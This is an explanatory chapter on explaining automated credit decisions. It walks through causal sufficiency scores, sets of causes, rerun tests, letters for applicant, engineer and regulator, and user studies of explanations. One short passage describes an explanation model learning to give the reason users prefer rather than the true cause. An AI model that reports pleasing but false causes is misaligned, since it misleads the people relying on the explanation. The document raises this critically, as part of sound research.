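A regulator is usually less interested in one file than in how often a cause changes decisions. Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, measure this with a system called LEWIS, named after the philosopher David Lewis. For two values of an attribute, x and a less favourable x′, its main scores are

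$$\text{sufficiency} = P(\text{accepted if } X = x \mid X = x',\ \text{refused})$$

$$\text{necessity} = P(\text{refused if } X = x' \mid X = x,\ \text{accepted})$$

Sufficiency is the probability that someone the program refused with the less favourable value, x′, would have been accepted with the better value, x. Necessity is the probability that someone the program accepted with x would have been refused with x′. A third score is the probability that a person would be accepted with x and refused with x′.

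In an example based on German credit data, LEWIS gives Maeve, a refused applicant, a sufficiency score of 28% for the purpose of her loan, which means she would have had a 28% chance of approval if she had wanted the money for furniture. Irrfan, an approved applicant, has a necessity score of 53% for his credit history, so a worse history would have given him a 53% chance of refusal.

The regulator in the loan case wants to know whether the lender refuses people with blank incomes whom it would accept on their true incomes, which is a question about sufficiency. Suppose 100 people left the income field blank, and the lender accepted 50 and refused 50. With their true incomes, the lender would have accepted 30 of the people it refused, and refused 10 of the people it accepted. The sufficiency score for recording the true income is 30/50, or 60%.

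The regulator could find this out by collecting the true incomes and rerunning the 100 applications. Without them, the score has to come from other data. Similar applicants who stated their incomes might show that 70 of the 100 would pass on their true incomes. Galhotra and colleagues derive a formula that, in this case, subtracts the actual acceptance rate and divides by the refusal rate:

$$\frac{0.70 - 0.50}{0.50} = 40\%$$

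This is too low because the formula assumes that the better value never turns an acceptance into a refusal. Recording the true income led to refusals for 10 people with low incomes who would otherwise have been accepted, and they cancelled out 10 of the people whom the fill-in rule had harmed. Without the assumption, we can infer from the two acceptance rates only that the score is between 40% and 100%. Galhotra and colleagues also provide bounds for such situations, and a regulator studying a fill-in rule should use those.

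LEWIS also needs a causal graph of the attributes. *Counterfactual Explanations of Black-box Machine Learning Models using Causal Discovery* (2024) combines the same scores with a graph learned from data and applies them to credit rating, but a learned graph can be wrong.

### Listing sets of causes

When causes overlap or act only together, a list of sets of features is clearer than a score for each feature. In *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens*, Biradar, Viswanathan and Zick (2021) look for sets of features whose values must all change to reverse a decision, so that changing only some of them would not reverse it. They prove that all these sets together form a necessary and sufficient condition for the decision.

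In one example, a loan program has four acceptance rules, and an applicant fails all of them. Changing any of four pairs of features could reverse the refusal: age and purpose, age and credit score, credit score and bank balance, or age and bank balance. The responsibility score used earlier for database rows gives all four features ½, because each needs one other feature to change with it, although age is in three of the pairs and purpose in only one. A Shapley-type score ranks age first, at 0.417, and purpose last, at 0.083, but unlike the list of pairs, it doesn't show which features have to change together.

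Oesterle, Blöbaum and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM*, ask the reverse question. Their method, ICECREAM, looks for the smallest sets of inputs that guarantee the outcome whatever values the other inputs take. The two kinds of set differ in the loan case, here in terms of the recorded values:

| Program | Sets that guarantee the refusal | Sets whose change can reverse it |
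|---|---|---|
| Score check only | Payments and income | Payments; income |
| Score check and job check | Payments and income; years | Payments and years; income and years |

Payments of 1.2 and the recorded income of 3.0 together guarantee a refusal. The payments alone don't, because someone with a high enough income could afford them. A change can reverse a refusal only if it breaks every set in the middle column. The second program has two such sets, so the applicant has to change two things.

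ICECREAM scores a set C by how far fixing its values moves the probability of the observed outcome y towards certainty:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\log P(Y = y \mid do(C))}{\log P(Y = y)}$$

A score of 1 means that the set guarantees the outcome. Oesterle and his co-authors describe a computer system that fails only if two components fail together. The first fails 10% of the time and the second 80%. When both have failed, the first scores 0.9 alone, the second scores 0.1, and the pair scores 1. The score is designed to give the rarer fault more credit, which fits people's habit of blaming whatever is abnormal. An engineer might still prefer to repair the component that fails 80% of the time.

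The team tested ICECREAM on a model that uses 21 features in German data to rate loan applications as high or low risk. For one high-risk application, ICECREAM selected age group, housing and job status, while SHAP's top three features were the purpose of the loan, housing and personal status. With ICECREAM's three features fixed, the prediction stayed stable while the team randomised all 18 others. With SHAP's ranking, it stayed stable only until 16 features had been randomised. Averaged over many applications, the two methods did about equally well, so ICECREAM's advantage is that it shows how many features are needed to keep a prediction stable. The search slows as the sets of features grow, and the team limited them to four features.

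The same approach works for training data. Gopher, a tool that Romila Pradhan and colleagues presented in 2022, searches for groups of training rows that share a simple description and contribute to a model's bias. It estimates how removing each group would change that bias, so the most promising groups still need to be tested by retraining the model without them.

### Testing the explanation

An explanation that joins several steps can fail at any of them, so it needs a test that runs from the changed cause to the decision. The lender could do this as follows:

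1. Run the saved pipeline on the original application. It should return a ratio of 40, a score of 25 and a refusal. If it doesn't, the saved data, code or settings aren't the ones that produced the decision.
2. Write down what each change should do before making it. For the income, the prediction is a score of 20 and an acceptance.
3. Make the change where the cause occurred and rerun every later step. This means entering 4.0 in the income field, not typing 30 over the ratio, which would skip the fill-in rule and the division.
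4. Compare the size of the change as well as the decision. A score of 21 would also mean an acceptance, but it would show that the explanation had missed something.
5. Include a change that should have no effect, such as 6 years in the job. If the score moves, the explanation has missed a path.
6. Try pairs of changes wherever causes might overlap or act only together.

If a prediction fails, the intermediate values show which step to check. Suppose the lender enters an income of 4.0 and the score is still 25. If the ratio is still 40, the program may be using a stored ratio instead of calculating a new one. If the ratio is 30, the problem must be in the scoring step.

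Changes to the training data also need to be tested over several training runs, because many models come out differently each time, even on the same data. Missier and colleagues mention that the results of influence methods vary between runs too. Someone repeating their Titanic example could train the network 20 times and count how often passenger 234 is among the three most influential.

The loan formula is the same after every training run, but suppose the lender used a neural network instead. It trains the network five times with C's record and five times without it, and gets these scores for our applicant:

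| Training data | Scores | Average | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| With C | 23, 24, 25, 26, 27 | 25 | 5 of 5 |
| Without C | 21, 22, 23, 24, 25 | 23 | 3 of 5 |

The averages differ by 2 points, as in the earlier calculation. But with only one run of each kind, the lender could have found anything from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 2. Even with five runs of each kind, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of removing C runs from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 0.3, so C might have had no effect. With 20 of each and the same spread, the interval would run from a fall of 3 points to a fall of 1.

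The lender should report that interval, the number of runs and how often the decision changed. Fixing the random seed and the order of the data would remove most of the variation, but the result would apply only to that training run.

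## Presenting the explanation and checking that it helps

The reruns showed that the lender would have accepted the application if the program had received either the true income or lower debt payments. The lender still has to explain this to people who have never seen the program. A feature attribution would give them "payment ratio +5, years in the job 0", and the provenance record would add "income 3.0, from the training median". An applicant who received only those two lines might not realise that anything had gone wrong.

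### The loan explanation in three versions

The lender writes to the applicant before anyone there knows the true income, so the letter can't just announce that the 3.0 was wrong. If the lender counts income after tax, the letter could read:

> We refused your loan application. You left the income field blank, so our program used 3,000 a month, the median income of past applicants, which may be wrong for you. Your debt payments of 1,200 a month are 40% of 3,000, and our limit is 34%. We would have accepted you with the same payments if your income were at least 3,530 a month after tax. If you earn that much, you can send us a recent payslip, and we will correct your file and run the program again. If you do earn 3,000, you would need to lower your debt payments to 1,020. You can also ask our lending manager, who can overrule the program, to review your case. We checked these figures by rerunning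 the program, and they apply as long as we do not change it.

The letter compares the refusal with an acceptance on the same debts, which is the contrast the applicant cares about. It also gives the source of the 3,000 figure and a warning not to rely on it.

The words "after tax" and the request for a payslip come from someone who knows about lending. Neither the attribution nor the provenance record shows which kind of income the lender means or what proof it accepts. Without the words "after tax", an applicant who earned 3,600 before tax might wrongly expect to qualify.

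The letter lists two things the applicant can change and names the person who can overrule the program. It promises acceptance by the program but makes no claim about repayment. It leaves out the score of 25 and the formula, because anyone can check the 34% limit with a calculator. It also omits the years in the job, which made no difference.

The explanation also leaves out the past applicants whose records shaped the formula, because our applicant can't check or change those records. *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives on Training Data Attribution Explanations*, drawing on interviews with 10 practitioners, found that end users were open to explanations based on training data but didn't necessarily prioritize them.

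Once the payslip confirms an income of 4.0, the engineer needs a different document:

> The income field was blank, which the form allows. The fill-in step inserted the training median, 3.0, which gave a ratio of 40 and a score of 25. The cutoff is 22, so the program refused the application. In reruns with the saved code and settings, an income of 4.0 gives a score of 20 and an acceptance, while six years in the job changes nothing. Retraining without training row C, with the median kept at 3.0, gives a score of 23, which is still a refusal. When the income field is blank, the program refuses every application with payments above 1.02 and accepts all the others, whatever the applicant earns. The proposed fix is to hold these applications and ask for the income, with a test on all past applications that had a blank income field. The author of the fill-in rule is responsible for the fix.

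The intermediate values and the note about the median are for anyone who repeats the reruns. The engineer doesn't need the applicant's name or advice about payslips.

For the regulator, we can use the earlier example of 100 people who left the field blank:

> Last year, 100 applicants left the income field blank. Our program used 3,000 a month for all of them, and accepted 50 and refused 50. We have since collected their true incomes and rerun all 100 applications with them. The program would have accepted 30 of the 50 people it refused, and refused 10 of the 50 people it accepted. We do not know how many of the 30 would have repaid their loans. Our credit risk team wrote the rule that filled in 3,000, and our head of lending approved it. We have stopped using it and are reopening the 30 applications. We can give you the code, the settings and the records without names, so that you can rerun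 the applications yourself.

This version includes the 10 wrong acceptances, which the lender would not have discovered from complaints. 30 out of 50 is exact if these are all the blank applications. If the lender had found only a random sample of a much larger group, it should also report a range, in this case about 46% to 72% of refusals.

### Finding a fault without knowing what to look for

Only experiments can show whether people use explanations like these three versions well. *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), by Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues, tested data scientists on a fault very similar to the lender's. The researchers used census data for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. For 10% of the people who earned more than that, they replaced their age with the average age, 38, as a careless rule for filling in missing values might. The model's predictions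 then jumped at age 38.

Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored the model, using either SHAP or the built-in charts of a model designed to be readable. The session covered six common problems, including the one with age. Only 4 of the 11 noticed the age problem, and the group noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One of them saw the jump at 38, couldn't explain it, and decided that it made sense because the chart showed it so clearly.

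The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it just as ready for use as the others did. About two thirds of all respondents considered the model ready. Fewer than 6% could accurately describe what the scores in an explanation of a single prediction meant.

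The two studies show that experts can look directly at the effect of a bad rule for filling in missing values and accept it. Neither study had a group without charts, so they don't show whether the charts did more harm than good.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained some models to rely on spurious signals. A spurious signal, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray, predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. The team asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a model that identifies dog breeds, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). One group saw no explanations. The table gives the median ratings.

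| Explanation | Not warned, sound model | Not warned, faulty model | Warned, sound model | Warned, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map of important pixels | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

People who hadn't been warned about possible spurious signals didn't clearly reject the faulty model, whichever explanation they saw. Heat maps and concept scores may have made them hesitate, since the median fell from 4 to 3. Of the people who had been warned, only those shown concept scores rejected the faulty model, and that method works only if someone has already thought of the right concept to test.

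In a separate analysis of X-ray models, the heat maps also had the opposite problem, often highlighting the hospital tag even when the model did not use it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown signals. It proposes a way to score explanation methods on how well they do this. But people may still miss a difference that a score can detect, so this doesn't overturn the results of the user study.

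Our applicant, who already knows the true income, has an advantage over all these participants, as long as the letter shows the 3,000 clearly.

### Explaining the training data

In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) studied explanations that describe a system's training data: how people collected it, whom it covers, its known problems and its recommended uses. After interviewing 17 people about an early version, they showed an improved one to 27 people with different levels of machine learning experience. Each person read about four systems. Two had training data with obvious problems, such as small samples, and the other two had fairly balanced training data.

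| Measure (scale) | Balanced data | Data with problems |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (6 to 42) | 31 | 26.5 |
| Perceived fairness (4 to 28) | 22.5 | 17.5 |
| Comfort with the system (1 to 7) | 5 | 4 |
| How well the explanation conveyed the data (1 to 7) | 6 | 6 |

These medians suggest that people noticed the problems and adjusted their trust. The differences in the first three rows are statistically significant, and machine learning experience made no significant difference. However, the problems always appeared in the systems for bail decisions and for reading facial expressions, while university admissions and speech recognition always had balanced data. People may trust software less when it recommends bail, whatever its data. The study also had no comparison group without explanations.

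Of the 27 interviewees, 22 said the content of the explanations affected their trust. The other 5 said they trusted the systems more just because someone had provided an explanation, a reaction that a careless lender could benefit from.

People in the first study also found information about who had created, funded and maintained the data less useful, so Anik and Bunt removed it. Their finding isn't a reason for the lender to leave out who is responsible, because the participants were judging imaginary systems and had no decision to contest.

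*EXMOS* (2024) comes closer to the engineer's situation. It describes a system that lets healthcare experts improve a prediction model by changing its training data. Its larger study, with 70 participants, compared explanations of the data, explanations of the model, and both together. According to *Lessons Learned from EXMOS User Studies* (2023), people who saw both improved the model's accuracy the most but found the task more demanding. Those who saw only model explanations struggled to improve the model and spent more time on average.

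This supports giving the engineer the fill-in rule along with the attribution scores. But the comparison favoured explanations of the data, because the task was to correct that data.

### Satisfaction, understanding and better decisions

A reader can like an explanation without understanding the system any better, and can understand the system better without making better decisions. In the loan case, a survey could measure whether applicants find the letter clear. To measure understanding, we could ask them whether an income of 3,600 would be enough. To measure decisions, we could check whether applicants with a wrong income on file send a payslip.

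*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) cites a study in which counterfactual explanations increased people's satisfaction and trust but didn't significantly help them predict what the system would do. In another study it cites, the explanations improved people's predictions but didn't reliably increase their confidence.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, measured both understanding and decisions. They randomly assigned 236 people to four groups, all of which estimated house prices with an AI's help. One group received no explanation, and the other three received feature importance scores, point counterfactuals and interval counterfactuals respectively. A point counterfactual gives one set of values that would have changed the output, such as an income of 3,700. An interval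 counterfactual, like the one in our letter, gives a range, such as any income of 3,530 or more.

In the first task, people saw the AI's prediction, with or without an explanation, and then estimated the true price. Those shown intervals made significantly smaller errors than those shown no explanation. On the scale of the team's statistical model, intervals reduced the error by 0.164, compared with 0.123 for point counterfactuals and 0.097 for importance scores. The last two effects weren't statistically significant. But the three explanation groups didn't differ significantly from one another, so the team's claim to have shown the "superiority" of intervals over the other explanations is too strong.

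In the second task, people saw only the house's features and estimated both the price and the AI's prediction. No group did significantly better. The explanations therefore helped people use a prediction they could see but didn't teach them how the AI worked.

In the third task, people chose whether to estimate the price themselves or leave it to the AI. The interval group chose the AI more often. For a given person, the odds of doing so were about 54 times as high, although the difference between the group averages is smaller than that suggests. The effect disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features. Relying on the AI was usually wise here because it tended to make smaller errors than people did, but it would have been a mistake with the loan program, which was using the wrong income.

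Explanations can also make people more confident without improving their understanding much. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how the language model GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. With 700 questions, such a small increase in accuracy could easily be chance. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a study of more than 1,500 people in which explanations made them more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, including the wrong ones.

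Better understanding should sometimes reduce trust. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) reports a study in which non-experts saw explanations that SHAP, LIME and three other tools produced for biased models. The better people understood the models, the less they trusted them, mostly because they noticed the bias. A lender that chose between two letters based on which one increased trust more might therefore pick the one that hid the blank field.

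### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested an explanation of the whole process from source data to a model's output. The closest experiments each test an explanation of only part of that process.

*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) tested showing people the source passages, or provenance, for answers that a language model had extracted from documents. Eight people checked answers using source passages identified by the paper's system, BLIP, passages from an ordinary search method, or no passages. They considered BLIP's passages the right length 82% of the time, which the paper reports as 61% higher than for the search method. Without passages, they often resorted to keyword searches. Some still found long passages hard to interpret, and one complained that the provenance looked like a search result and didn't explain the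 answer. Because the study had only eight participants, its findings are mainly useful as ideas for design.

*CausalXRL* (2026) tested causal explanations by having people predict the behaviour of a program that plays a strategy game. One group could inspect small causal graphs for individual decisions, and the other could inspect SHAP scores. Only the SHAP group could also look back at earlier moments in the game, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the graphs from the effect of looking back.

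The lender could run a better test by giving people invented application files, half of which contain a wrong estimated income. Each person would play the applicant, knowing their true income and debts, and would randomly receive a feature ranking, the same ranking with the source of each value, or the full letter. The researchers would count how many people asked for the right correction, and how many asked for one when nothing was wrong. If 20% found the error with the ranking and 40% found it with the letter, the study would need about 80 people with a faulty file for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

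### Explanations written by a language model

A language model can turn scores and records into readable sentences, answer follow-up questions and adapt the wording to the reader. *From Feature Importance to Natural Language Explanations Using LLMs with RAG* (Tekkesinoglu and Kunze, 2024) describes a system that does this for an image classifier. The system gives the language model a table of the prediction, the features and their importance, so that it uses the table instead of guessing. The instructions, which follow Miller, call for social, causal, selective and contrastive explanations, and the language model has to infer the causes from the table.

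Their own example shows why that is risky. The classifier gave one street scene a 52% probability of being a parking lot. The team removed each kind of object from the image in turn, recorded the new probability, and converted it to an importance score from 0 to 10.

| Object removed | New probability of "parking lot" | Importance score |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 17% | 10 |
| Traffic symbols | 52% | 4 |
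| Driveways | 76% | 0 |

The traffic symbols scored 4 even though removing them didn't change the probability, while the driveways scored 0 even though removing them raised it by 24 points. The formula measures each result from the highest probability found, 76%, instead of the original 52%. A language model that relied on the scores could falsely write that the traffic symbols supported the prediction and the driveways were irrelevant. The middle column has the correct information, but the model would have to use it instead of the scores.

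In the evaluation, the responses had the four intended qualities, but an explanation can have all four and still give the wrong cause. Gomes and colleagues describe how training could make this more likely. If users prefer to hear that a car stopped for a red light, a separate explanation model may learn to give that reason even when the car stopped because of rain.

In the loan case, a language model given the attribution scores and the provenance record might write the sentences in the left column below. The lender should check each sentence against the evidence before sending it.

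| Sentence | Evidence | Action |
|---|---|---|
| "Your payment ratio added 5 points to your score." | Correct compared with the reference applicant | Add the comparison |
| "Your low income made the ratio high." | Field blank; 3.0 came from the training median | Replace with the source of the 3.0 |
| "Your short time in the job also counted against you." | Changing the years to 6 leaves the score at 25 | Delete |
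| "High debts cause people to default." | None; the reruns test only the program | Delete |
| "Lower debt payments would get you accepted." | 1.10 gives a refusal; 1.02 gives an acceptance | Give the amount |

The second and fourth sentences are the most likely to mislead because they sound like common sense. The second presents an estimate as a fact about the applicant, and the fourth presents a statement about the program as a statement about the world.

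To make checking easier, the lender can require the language model to attach a provenance entry or a rerun to every claim. Ordinary software can then compare the numbers in the claim with those in the entry or rerun. A provenance entry is enough to support "we used 3,000", but a claim containing "because" or "would have" needs a rerun, and a claim about borrowers in general needs evidence about borrowers. The lender should remove any unsupported claim.

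Checking sentences one by one won't reveal what is missing, so the lender also needs a list of required facts, with the blank field at the top. A second language model may help with the checking, but it could make the same mistakes as the first. For a letter as short as ours, a fixed template with spaces for the numbers is safer. Language models are more useful for answering the applicant's questions afterwards.

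### The costs of telling people more

A more detailed explanation can harm the people in the training data. Past applicant C had debt payments equal to half of their income and a high risk rating. If the lender told our applicant that "a past customer with payments at 50% of income" had raised our applicant's score, a relative or neighbour of C might recognise them. The engineer can look up row C under access controls, but the letter to our applicant should leave out C's details.

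The median income of only three past applicants is one person's exact income, but a median of thousands reveals almost nothing about any individual. The regulator's files carry a greater privacy risk, because someone could recognise an unusual combination of income and debts even with the names removed. The lender should provide those files through a secure system.

Trade secrets are a smaller problem here. The letter reveals the 34% limit but not the risk formula, since a score of 5 + 0.5R with a cutoff of 22 produces the same decisions as a score of R with a cutoff of 34. With a more complex model, a competitor could collect many letters and work out the decision boundary. The lender can slow this by giving each person only the changes relevant to their case, while still disclosing which of their data it used.

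The risk of gaming is more serious. The letter shows that a blank income counts as 3,000, so people with low incomes and small debts could work out that leaving the field blank helps them. Keeping the rule secret wouldn't stop the program from making wrong decisions about people who leave it blank innocently. It would be better to ask for every missing income and check it against a payslip, which would remove the loophole.

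Finally, explanations can burden the reader. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* also cites a study in which longer explanations, repeated variables and more new concepts made the 100 participants slower and less satisfied. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Negative Consequences of Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2023) call for research on such harms. In their earlier interviews, one machine learning expert worried that a list of known problems would make people complain even about a fair system.

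Some of those complaints would waste the lender's time, but our applicant's would be justified. The lender can limit overload by putting the blank field and the 3,000 in the first paragraph and offering the full record on request.
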